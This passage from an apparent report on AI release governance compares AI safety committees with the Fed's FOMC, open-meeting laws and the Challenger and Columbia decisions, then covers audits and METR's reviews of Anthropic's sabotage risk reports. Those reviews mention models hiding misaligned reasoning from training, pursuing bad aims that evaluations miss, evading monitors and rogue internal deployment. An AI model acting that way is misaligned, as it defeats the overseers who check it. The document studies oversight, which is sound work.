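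The formal meeting restrains such deals somewhat. The member who cares least about reputation has the most reason to break one, but a single vote against the project can stop it only if the rules require unanimity. In this model, the chance to object in the public discussion limits bad deals more than the chance to vote against them, because once one member objects, the others have less reputation left to protect and some may vote no as well. Staying away from the pre-meeting achieves less, because the absent member does not hear the other views and may look like the lone doubter.

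*Is Transparency To No Avail?* (Swank and Visser, 2013), the journal version, concludes that transparency "does not improve accountability, but it might improve the decision", compared with a committee that both talks and votes in secret. Opening the formal meeting may help because members must be willing to defend their private deal in public. But it also pushes the real discussion into a pre-meeting with no voting rule, where the result may depend on seniority, prestige or rhetoric. The 2007 paper treats this unpredictability as a drawback, so the claim is only that openness might improve decisions.

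A safety committee at an AI company meets in private, so the people judging its members would be the chief executive and the board. They often cannot tell whether a risk assessment was right, which gives members a reason to appear united. Whether this leads to too many approvals depends on which choice needs agreement. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007) explain in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* that members who care about their reputations lean towards the option that requires them to agree. If a company would launch unless its committee agreed to stop, then by the same reasoning, the committee would block launches too often.

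Other models give different results. In *Decision Making in Committees*, members who vote in secret go along with existing biases, so they vote against a reform more often when it needs a supermajority. So economic theory gives no general reason to expect secrecy to produce too many approvals. A wish to please a chief executive who wants to launch would lead more directly to excess approvals, but Swank and Visser's model does not include that motive.

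The model also assumes that everyone attends a single pre-meeting and tells the truth there, but Swank and Visser acknowledge that real members may meet in pairs or mislead one another. They also find that members who know how able they are may posture even in a fully open meeting. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* treats that self-knowledge as an important feature of real committees, and its title suggests that openness can prevent members from pooling what they know.

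### Better decisions and hidden disagreements

In Swank and Visser's model, an informal pre-meeting reaches the same decision as a fully open discussion, as long as no member cares too much about reputation. The public loses only the ability to judge individual members. If the results of a decision become known later, members have another reason to talk beforehand, because each can forecast better after hearing the others.

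Meyer and Rowan also defend informal coordination. They write that the confidence a formal structure creates is "in no way fraudulent", because people committed to the organisation work hard behind the scenes to make things run. They take no position on whether decoupled organisations are more or less effective overall. By Murati's account, her private check with Kwon protected a formal review at OpenAI.

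Settling matters before the meeting can hide disagreement from the people above the committee. A chief executive who receives a unanimous recommendation cannot tell whether all seven members agreed from the start or four of them persuaded the other three. If he knew that the head of security had objected until the previous evening, he might postpone the launch for a week. The board committee has the same difficulty, and usually hears about the matter later. A pre-meeting also has no rule on who must attend, so the one person who has read the security report closely may not be there.

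Talking before the meeting may help members make a better decision, but it can also hide their disagreements from the board, which is then less able to notice a bad decision. For releases that could cause severe harm, the hidden disagreement probably matters more, since a company has a board committee partly to catch rare, serious mistakes. Members could keep most of the benefits of the discussion and still tell the board who disagreed and why.

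### What a run of approvals proves

Neither a company nor its critics can conclude much from a long run of approvals. The company might cite the run as evidence that its proposals are sound, and a critic might cite it as evidence that the committee never refuses. A short calculation with invented rates shows how weak this evidence is. Suppose that an independent committee approves 90 percent of proposals and a ratifying committee approves 99 percent. Suppose also that, for each kind of committee, one approval makes the next neither more nor less likely.

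A ratifying committee is then 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, times as likely as an independent one to approve any given proposal. Twelve approvals in a row multiply the odds that the committee is only ratifying by 1.1^12, or about 3.1. An outsider who began with even odds would now think ratification about 76 percent likely. This justifies suspicion but not much more, because an independent committee would approve twelve in a row 28 percent of the time.

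If teams withdraw their weak proposals beforehand, as expected under Friedrich's rule, an independent committee might approve 98 percent of what reaches it. Twelve approvals would then multiply the odds that the committee only ratifies by about 1.13, raising the same outsider's estimate from 50 to 53 percent. A refusal is more informative in both cases, because a ratifying committee refuses only one proposal in a hundred.

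| Approval rate of the independent committee | Twelve approvals multiply the odds of ratification by | One refusal favours independence by | Approvals needed to outweigh one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.1 | 10 to 1 | 25 |
| 98% | 1.13 | 2 to 1 | 69 |

The assumption that cases are independent is probably wrong at an AI company. Successive models often share safeguards, tests and staff, and a committee that has accepted a safeguard once tends to accept it again. If twelve approvals amount to only three separate judgements, the factor of 3.1 falls to about 1.3.

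A more serious difficulty is that outsiders usually count releases, which include only models that nobody stopped. If refusals never become public, outsiders see an unbroken run of approvals whether or not the committee is independent, so the run is not evidence either way. A known refusal may not show independence either, because the committee may only have confirmed what executives had already decided. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra leaves that possibility open.

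### Records that would separate the explanations

A log of withdrawn proposals would show how many launches the committee had affected without voting on them. An auditor could then calculate the approval rate across all the proposals that teams had begun to prepare, not just those that reached the meeting. The log would need to give the reason for each withdrawal as well as the date, because a team may drop a product for lack of demand. A note that the team expected the committee to find the cybersecurity protections too weak would be good evidence of an anticipated reaction.

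Successive drafts of the launch plan would show what changed before the meeting. Suppose the 3 May draft offers a model to everyone and the 10 May draft, written after a talk with the committee's chair, offers it only to selected testers. The committee has then influenced the release, even if its meeting on 12 May lasts ten minutes. If only the wording of the safety report changed that week, while the launch date, customers and safeguards stayed the same, decoupling would be the more likely explanation.

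Neither record would show a private deal among the members. To detect one, an auditor would need each member's position before the pre-meeting, after it and at the formal decision. If three of seven members opposed a launch on Monday and none did on Thursday, the three may have been persuaded or may have agreed to present a united front. A new test result or a stronger safeguard in between would suggest persuasion. If the only change was that the chief executive had spoken to them, pressure would be more likely.

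A committee's public explanation is a poor substitute for these notes. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026), a paper on the US Federal Reserve, points out that members negotiate such a statement before publishing it, so it may omit the same disagreements as the vote does. Researchers, including Swank and colleagues, have been able to compare what members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee said in discussion with how they voted.

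Keeping notes of positions has drawbacks. People who have written down an opinion may find it harder to change their minds, and if they expect the notes to become public, they may talk to one another before writing them. A company could reduce both problems by showing the notes only to the board committee and an auditor, and by asking for them on the day the test results arrive, before anyone has arranged a pre-meeting.

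## Evidence from central banks, open-meeting laws and accident inquiries

The best evidence on how keeping a record changes a committee's behavior comes from the US Federal Reserve. Its rate-setting body, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), consists of seven governors in Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional banks. All 19 members join the discussion, but only twelve vote at a time. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended the rule to new ones.

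Greenspan had told a House committee that members could not test half-formed ideas if they expected to see them in print, and that the public record might become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The members had not asked for the change or expected it. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought their discussions were private with what they said once they knew the public would read their words.

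### What members said after 1993

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, made that comparison first. FOMC votes are usually unanimous or close to it, so they also looked for disagreement with Greenspan in the discussion. Members voiced less disagreement after 1993. But a before-and-after comparison cannot establish that publication was the cause, since members may have disagreed less because the economy changed.

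Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, designed a stricter test. They studied four years on either side of the change and the 19 members who were serving when it happened, which gave them 920 observations, each covering one member at one meeting. They reasoned that publication should matter most to members with little experience, whose reputations were still unsettled. Their main equation is

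y_it = α_i + δ_t + ηE_it + φ(T_t × E_it) + ε_it

where y is some feature of what member i said at meeting t, such as the number of questions, E is the member's years in the Federal Reserve system, and T is 0 before November 1993 and 1 afterwards. The term α accounts for each member's habits, δ for anything that affected everyone at a meeting, such as a recession, and ε for chance. The term η allows for the ordinary effect of experience, so φ measures how far a member's response to publication depended on experience.

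For the count of numbers that members quoted when discussing the economy, φ was −0.21, so a newcomer's count rose by 4.2 more than that of a colleague with 20 more years in the system. That difference is about half the pre-1993 average of 8.32.

Each meeting had two relevant parts. Members first gave prepared views of the economy, and Greenspan said little. He then opened the policy discussion with his own proposal, and the others responded. The table gives the average change for all members, then the extra change for a newcomer compared with a colleague with 20 more years of experience. All figures are percentages of the pre-1993 average.

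| Measure | Economy: all members | Economy: extra for newcomers | Policy: all members | Policy: extra for newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +10 (weak evidence) | No clear change | +30 | No clear change |
| Separate statements | No clear change | No clear change | −16 | −34 |
| Questions | No clear change | No clear change | −29 | −52 |
| Numbers quoted | +53 | +48 | +45 | +78 |

Newcomers seem to have prepared more, since they brought more figures to the first part of the meeting and raised a wider range of topics than their colleagues. They also conformed more in the policy discussion, asking fewer questions, keeping to a narrower range of topics and giving their views in a few long statements.

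The evidence that newcomers dissented less is weaker than the evidence for the fall in questions. Hansen and colleagues estimated each member's probability of dissent from the topics the member discussed, and found that newcomers became 3.5 percent more likely than veterans to go along with Greenspan. When they instead used Meade and Stasavage's direct record of spoken dissent, the effect was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Some of the average fall in statements may come from the Fed's staff, who lightly edited the transcripts after 1993 and may have removed short interjections.

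Hansen and colleagues weighed preparation against conformity by measuring how much each member's topics reappeared in what others discussed later. Newcomers' influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 1.6 to 12.4 percent, depending on how similarity was measured. They concluded that the benefit of better preparation probably outweighed the harm from conformity. This is encouraging, but a chairman can take up a topic without being persuaded, and they do not claim that monetary policy improved.

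### Whether the real discussion moved elsewhere

Swank and Visser's model predicts that when a committee's discussions become public, its members will hold the real debate in a pre-meeting. The FOMC transcripts fit that prediction, since members asked fewer questions and read out longer statements, but they would look the same if members had only become afraid of appearing ignorant. Neither Meade and Stasavage nor Hansen and colleagues observed conversations moving out of the meeting, because both worked from records of what members said inside it.

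Fed policymakers certainly talked privately before meetings. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, wrote that when he joined, Greenspan visited each governor separately in the week before a meeting to explain his views and which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues checked whether these visits explained their results by removing all the governors except Greenspan from the sample. The results became stronger, so the visits probably did not produce them. But the check does not measure whether the visits became longer or more frequent after 1993, which a test of the prediction would have to do.

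One small piece of evidence points the other way. In the same eight years, the FOMC discussed monetary policy in 16 conference calls before the change and only five after it, so members evidently did not move their debates to group calls. But the Fed also kept transcripts of many of these calls, so a member who wanted privacy had little reason to prefer them to visiting someone's office.

The private visits mattered because Greenspan had so much influence over the decision. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) reports that the chair's preferred change in policy passes almost one-for-one into the final decision, while other members' preferences have only a weak effect. Hansen and colleagues similarly describe the FOMC of those years as an advisory committee with a single decision-maker. A governor who heard on Tuesday which way Greenspan was leaning therefore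 had a good idea of the result a week before the vote.

Meyer still denied that the meeting was a "ritual dance". He wrote that policy often developed over two or more meetings, and that a discussion could change his mind even when it could not change his vote that day. Greenspan may therefore have settled one meeting's decision beforehand while remaining open to arguments about the next. A committee's approval of its chairman's proposal is weak evidence that the discussion had no effect.

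### Open-meeting laws and serial conversations

The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 requires many federal bodies headed by several members to announce their meetings and, with exceptions, hold them in public. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) is not bound by the Act and meets in private, but says it follows similar rules. Hansen and colleagues write that the Act prohibits the whole committee from meeting beforehand, but they could not rule out earlier talks between two members.

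This allows serial conversations. A chair with six colleagues can see them one at a time, tell each what the others think and count the votes without holding a gathering that legally counts as a meeting. Members of a federal body can also vote on circulated papers without meeting.

In a 1984 case about the Federal Communications Commission, the Supreme Court held that the Act covers discussions only if they are focused enough on particular proposals that members are likely to form reasonably firm positions. Informal background discussions are therefore exempt. This is nearly the same as the distinction between preparation and ratification. It is sensible but hard to enforce, because nobody outside the room knows how firm a member's position has become.

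California's Brown Act, which covers local bodies such as city councils and school boards, prohibits a majority of members from using a series of communications, directly or through intermediaries, to discuss or decide the body's business outside a meeting. Staff may still brief members separately, provided they don't pass on one member's views to another. An AI company could adopt a similar rule. A specialist could explain the test results to each member of the safety committee separately, but the product manager could not tell members who had already agreed.

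The effectiveness of open-meeting laws is difficult to measure because officials who break them in private conversations have reason to keep those conversations out of their email. Research on the Fed is a poor substitute because the FOMC published its records but kept its meetings closed. The laws are therefore useful mainly as examples of which private discussions legislators and judges have prohibited, and they offer little evidence of how often officials break the rules.

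### The night before the Challenger launch

Accident investigators can sometimes recover what was said in private by questioning the participants. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs almost hour by hour how NASA came to launch Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal.

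Under NASA's careful approval process, contractors certified their parts in writing, and the certificates went up through NASA's project managers to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight. Moore held his review on 15 January, and NASA certified every part of the shuttle as ready. The commission found that NASA had followed the procedure. But the O-ring problems appeared nowhere in several inches of paperwork, even though engineers had been studying them for months.

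On the afternoon of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that built the boosters, learned that temperatures well below freezing were forecast for the next morning's launch. In a first telephone conference at 5:45 pm, the company argued for a delay. Judson Lovingood, a manager at Marshall, the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, thought Thiokol was recommending a delay and wanted to alert Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, who was on the same call, thought the engineers were only raising questions and did not alert Aldrich.

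The second conference began at 8:45 pm. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that cold rubber would be slower to seal the joint, and that the worst leak of soot past an O-ring had occurred on the coldest launch so far, when the rings were at 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius). Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below that temperature. But soot had also escaped on a launch at 75 degrees, and when NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he could not.

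George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, rejected Thiokol's reading of the data. He later agreed that he may have asked whether the company wanted him to wait until April, because he thought it was proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch.

At about 10:30 pm, Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately, but they took about half an hour. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Rogers Commission that NASA had asked for a reassessment, but Mulloy denied directing one. During the private discussion, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch again, using a sketch and photographs of the soot, until they felt that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager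 present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then decided to recommend the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of it.

When the conference resumed at 11 pm, Joe Kilminster, one of the four managers, read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered, though engineers who had opposed the launch half an hour earlier were still on the call. At the launch site, McDonald went on arguing for a delay after the call, but Kilminster signed the recommendation and faxed it before midnight. About half an hour after the conference, Mulloy and Reinartz spoke to Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters but did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the director of the launch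 site testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

Thiokol's managers had settled the company's position in the caucus, and the 11 pm statement ratified it in the formal conference. Boisjoly's *Ethical Decisions* also calls the caucus the forum that produced the decision to launch. He was there, though he had also lost the argument. Hardy's promise let the company veto the launch in practice until its managers returned to the call, so the effective decision was plausibly made in the caucus. It may also have been made earlier, when Reinartz chose not to tell Aldrich, which kept the question from the officials with the most authority to postpone.

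Lund's explanation for changing his mind is probably the most useful part of the testimony. He was used to proving to Marshall that the boosters were ready to fly, but that evening he was trying to prove that they would fail, and could not. With so little data from cold launches, whichever side had the burden of proof was likely to lose the argument.

### Diane Vaughan's explanation

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, "to accommodate a major customer". It also criticised Marshall for trying to resolve serious problems internally instead of reporting them. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, the commission's view was that managers at both organisations knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

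The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the accident, as Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* notes. She described a process she called the normalisation of deviance. Engineers and managers found damage that the design was not supposed to allow, studied it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. Each safe return made the damage look more ordinary, until people inside the programme accepted evidence that would have alarmed a newcomer. In her account, the managers mostly followed NASA's rules and shared the beliefs of the people around them, and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

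Some of the commission's own evidence supports her. In July 1985, after an O-ring failed to seal, NASA placed a formal constraint on later launches. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row without Aldrich or Moore knowing. Marshall had also stopped classifying O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so staff no longer had to file a report each time it happened.

The commission and Vaughan differ most over how to interpret the managers' silence. The commission treated it as a failure of communication. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reports that Mulloy insisted the issue belonged at his level because no launch rule had been broken, and that William Lucas, Marshall's director, said the "reporting chain" did not require him to pass it on. Their answers fit Vaughan's account of managers following rules, but Aldrich testified that the rules did require managers to report critical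 problems to him. Whether Mulloy complied therefore depends on whether the O-rings were a critical problem, and years of safe flights had influenced his judgment of that.

The two explanations also suggest different remedies. If poor communication was the problem, a rule requiring managers to pass objections upward might have stopped the launch. But if Vaughan is right, senior officials might have received the warning along with six earlier waivers and been reassured. Both explanations seem necessary to understand the caucus. Thiokol's engineers had known about the same damage for years and had accepted earlier flights, yet they opposed this one, so habit alone does not explain why their managers overruled them.

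### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers reviewing the film noticed the strike the next morning, according to Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight*. Columbia broke apart on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. NASA's managers had two weeks to consider the damage, compared with one night at Thiokol.

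Foam strikes had become familiar too. The tank's design rules did not allow it to shed foam, but debris had destroyed more than 300 heat-resistant tiles on Columbia's first flight in 1981, according to SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster*. The shuttle had returned safely after each earlier strike. According to *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*, schedule pressure led managers to accept parts that fell short of their specifications, on the grounds that earlier flights had succeeded.

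The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the accident's organisational causes included an "informal chain of command" and decision-making processes that operated outside NASA's rules. It argued that many inquiries stop after identifying a technical fault and a person to blame. Spaceflight Now reported that the board held individuals responsible for their actions but thought that replacing them would not solve the problem.

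Engineers assessing the strike wanted in-orbit images of the wing. Managers asked whether anyone had a formal requirement for them, found none and stopped the request through informal conversations. The request failed partly because it was informal, even though managers had also acted informally in stopping it. Like Lund, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, but they needed the images to show how serious the damage was.

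NASA had formal safety bodies throughout. Its safety staff attended the mission management team's meetings, but they relied on the shuttle programme for money and much of their information, and did little to challenge its conclusions. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority with its own funding and control over waivers. A manager who wanted to waive a requirement would then need agreement from someone whose budget did not depend on the launch schedule.

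### What carries over to AI companies

The burden of proof matters at AI companies too. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI restricted work on Astra, because neither company could rule out a dangerous capability. Requiring proof of safety, rather than proof of danger, protects a safety team whose results are troubling but inconclusive. Under deadline pressure, a senior manager can reverse this burden without changing the policy by asking the team, the night before a launch, to show that the model is dangerous. An auditor could look for such requests in messages from the last few days before the launch.

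NASA's waivers suggest another simple check. A company could count how many times in a row it has accepted the same weakness, such as a monitor that a model can evade or an outside test that ran out of time, and give the board that count with each new request to accept it. If Aldrich had known about the six consecutive waivers, they might have worried him more than any single one.

The Fed evidence supports keeping records, but their effect depends on who reads them. FOMC members were anxious to impress experts and future employers outside the committee. OpenAI's SAG members depend on the company's leadership for reappointment. If only the leadership read their transcripts, members might conform more without preparing better, so it would be safer for the board committee and an auditor to read them.

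The Bank of England separates the two effects. Members of its rate-setting committee spend the first day of their meeting in open debate and the second reading prepared statements. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first. Hansen and colleagues favour this arrangement because members still have a reason to prepare and can test ideas freely. A safety committee could do the same, with the chief executive speaking last. At the Fed, conformity appeared in the part of the meeting that Greenspan opened with his own proposal, though the researchers did not test whether the order of speaking caused it.

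Other parts of the comparison are weaker. The Fed and NASA are public bodies, and a presidential commission could question NASA's managers in public about a telephone call. AI companies have narrower disclosure duties, and most of their internal discussions stay private. The FOMC also decides much the same question eight times a year, which gave researchers hundreds of comparable observations. An AI company releases a few major models a year, each with different capabilities and safeguards, so a similar study would take decades.

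NASA could recover its boosters from the sea and measure the damage to each O-ring. AI companies have no equivalent part to examine after a release with no apparent problems, and harm may go unnoticed or be hard to trace to a model. But they can run the same test on the same model thousands of times before launch, an advantage over Thiokol, the booster contractor, which had hardly any data from cold launches.

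The Fed has no competitor that gains when it postpones a decision. Thiokol had an important customer to satisfy, and an AI company may lose customers to a rival within weeks, so the Fed research probably understates the pressure on a safety committee. But a shuttle launch cannot be done in part, while an AI company can release a model to a hundred testers and wait, so its managers have a last-minute compromise that Thiokol's managers lacked.

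## What internal auditors and outside evaluators can see

After the Challenger accident, investigators could question NASA's managers about a private telephone call. Nobody appears to have examined an AI company's release in that way, but two groups can see more than the public can. Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's procedures work. Outside evaluators come from other organisations and study the company's models, or its arguments about risk, on terms they negotiate with it.

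### Models, arguments and decisions

Model testers try to find out what a model can do. OpenAI describes this as open-ended work in which outside teams use their own methods to assess a particular capability, such as hacking. Reviewers of a risk argument read the company's case that a model is safe enough and judge whether the evidence supports it. Auditors of a decision ask who knew what, who agreed to the outcome, and when.

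For Astra, a test could show whether the model can break into a browser, and a review could show whether OpenAI's Safeguards Report justified its conclusion. Only an audit of the decision could show when the company's leaders settled on a September launch, and whether they would have dropped that plan if the SAG had objected. A model can pass its tests and have a sound safety argument even if the SAG sees the results and the argument only after executives have set the launch date.

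The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments can complement a company's own safety processes and corporate governance but cannot replace them, because internal teams know their systems far better. Internal teams also know far more about how the company makes decisions, since a newcomer may not know which weekly meeting actually matters.

### An auditor inside the company

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, proposed in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that these companies set up an internal audit team to assess their risk management, controls and governance. Such a team is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, usually through an audit committee.

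Schuett relies on the Institute of Internal Auditors' "three lines" model. Research and product teams manage the risks of their own work, specialists in risk and compliance advise and challenge them, and internal auditors tell the board whether both groups are doing their jobs. At OpenAI, the SAG would belong with the specialists. An auditor would therefore check the SAG's work as well as the product team's, and report to the board rather than to Altman.

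According to Schuett, an audit team could find practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and receive reports from whistleblowers. He also warns that the team adds friction, that senior managers may capture it, and that its value depends on the auditors' skill. Capture seems the most serious danger here, because the people who schedule launches may also control the auditors' budgets and careers. The board would have to control both for the auditors to be independent in practice.

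An audit of release decisions would have two parts. The auditor would first ask whether the procedure could work if everyone followed it. For example, OpenAI's published rules set no minimum time between the delivery of a report and the SAG's recommendation, and an auditor could criticise that before examining any launches.

The auditor would then choose several proposed releases, including some the company cancelled, and work backwards from each approval. Document logs may show which version of the safety report the signatory opened, and when. Calendars show who met beforehand, while messages and launch plans show when staff began to treat a date as firm. Finally, the auditor would interview the participants separately and ask each what would have stopped the launch.

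Suppose a chief executive first opens the safety report on the morning of 20 May and signs the approval that day, but the sales team had already confirmed the launch with partners on 6 May. The auditor would know to ask whether the launch could still have been cancelled after 6 May, and the board would have the answer in writing. The dates alone would not prove that it was too late to cancel, because the executive may have heard the results from the head of safety a week earlier and given the sales team permission to cancel.

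Corridor conversations leave no record, so even a good auditor would sometimes depend on what people remember and are willing to say. An internal auditor can at least return with more questions and follow several releases over a few years. If the safety sign-off regularly comes two weeks after the sales team's confirmation, the directors should worry, even if each case has a reasonable explanation.

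Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team writes critical reviews of the company's risk reports. These reviews are useful, but they concern the quality of the reports' arguments, which a team can judge without knowing when executives chose a launch date.

### METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is the fullest account of how an outsider reviews a risk argument. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions a model takes by itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic asked METR to judge the argument and to comment publicly on the passages it planned to remove from the published version.

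Anthropic gave a small METR team the complete report and a draft of the Alignment Stress-Testing team's review. It also shared sample data from its alignment tests and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not passed the autonomy threshold for ASL-4, the level of safeguards above ASL-3. METR could ask Anthropic's staff questions in a shared Slack channel.

METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of the assumptions behind METR's conclusions. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing out misaligned reasoning, since a model trained that way might learn to hide it. Anthropic at first indicated that this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. There is no sign that Anthropic meant to mislead METR,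 but its first answer was unreliable, and METR discovered this only because it had the time and permission to ask again.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic advertised for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's.

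This method would suit an audit of a release. The company could state in writing when it first promised a partner access to the model, and the auditor could ask the same question of engineers and sales staff who had not read its answer. But one interview is far from enough, particularly if the person volunteered.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue a bad aim "instinctually", without writing anything that Anthropic's evaluations would catch, though METR considered this unlikely. METR raised 23 issues in an early draft of its review, six of them significant, and 12 in the final version, three significant, after Anthropic addressed many of the original issues. METR also found the redactions reasonable on balance. Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and changed nothing.

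METR did not examine how Anthropic had decided to release either model. Its official review began on 20 August 2025, three months after the launch of Opus 4, so it could not have affected that launch. The evidence about the ASL-4 threshold was the most relevant to release decisions, because Anthropic had used it to make a formal ruling. METR could use that evidence to help judge whether the ruling was reasonable, but not to find out whether anyone had committed to a launch date first.

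METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of non-compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy concerning sabotage. That answer might not include a complaint that said only that executives had rushed an approval.

### What METR has examined since

METR's later work includes one evaluation before formal sign-off and one review after it. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI deployed it, when the results could still affect the release decision, but it examined the model rather than how OpenAI made that decision. METR (2026) also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post about the results. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report dated 11 February 2026, six days after Anthropic had released the model.

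Reviews after a release can still change a company's documents. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of AI systems automating research, then issued an updated review in which it anticipated changes to the report and expected Anthropic to make similar ones in the public version. A company's staff may be more careful about the next report if an outside reviewer can prompt the company to revise this one in May, though Anthropic did not have METR's review before it approved the model.

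In May 2026, METR also published a wider study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of "rogue deployment", roughly the danger that AI agents the companies use internally could operate outside their developers' control. It was not designed to examine how executives approve a release.

METR's work on the speed of AI research at Anthropic came closer to a formal decision. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed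 up its own development?* adds that METR also used informal Slack polls of employees. Asking employees about a conversation on a launch date would be no harder than asking about a person's productivity.

The rate matters for governance because Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' work, wrote that the threshold appeared to have already been crossed. This was her own reading of the policy, and Anthropic makes the formal determination. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer is now Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against its policy.

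METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public risk report in August, the company described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company exceeded that figure overall. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible, but it left out a good deal of doubt.

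An auditor could make the same comparison for a release by checking the system card against the report that the signatory read. For Astra, this would show whether the SAG had seen the qualifications that OpenAI added to the card six days after the launch.

Anthropic's redactions made METR's conclusions hard for others to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. McCandlish acknowledged the drawback in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might help competitors go faster.

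That defence is strong for training methods but weak for most facts about a decision. A rival learns almost nothing useful from the date a committee received a report or the name of the person who asked for a delay. An audit of a release should therefore have fewer redactions than METR's study of research speed, unless the company also redacts details because they are embarrassing.

No outside evaluator appears to have published an account of how an AI company decided to release a model. METR's *Updates* list, which runs to 5 November 2026, includes model tests, reviews of risk reports and studies of monitoring, but no title about a release decision. METR does not seem to be planning such an account either. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes assessing whether models are misaligned, whether agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much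 AI is accelerating research.

### Evaluators with desks in the building

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR researchers had company laptops, office space and access to roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. They are embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to some of its systems and staff. McCandlish said the study of research speed was separate from this programme and had begun well before it.

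The terms followed a dispute over publication. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters article published by CNA, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

Anthropic now has three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Only METR is in the highest tier, where it has publication rights similar to the middle tier's and access like an employee's.

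OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, but OpenAI linked the new agreements to the White House Accord, a voluntary pact that AI companies signed later that month. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's offer of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and discussions with the staff responsible.

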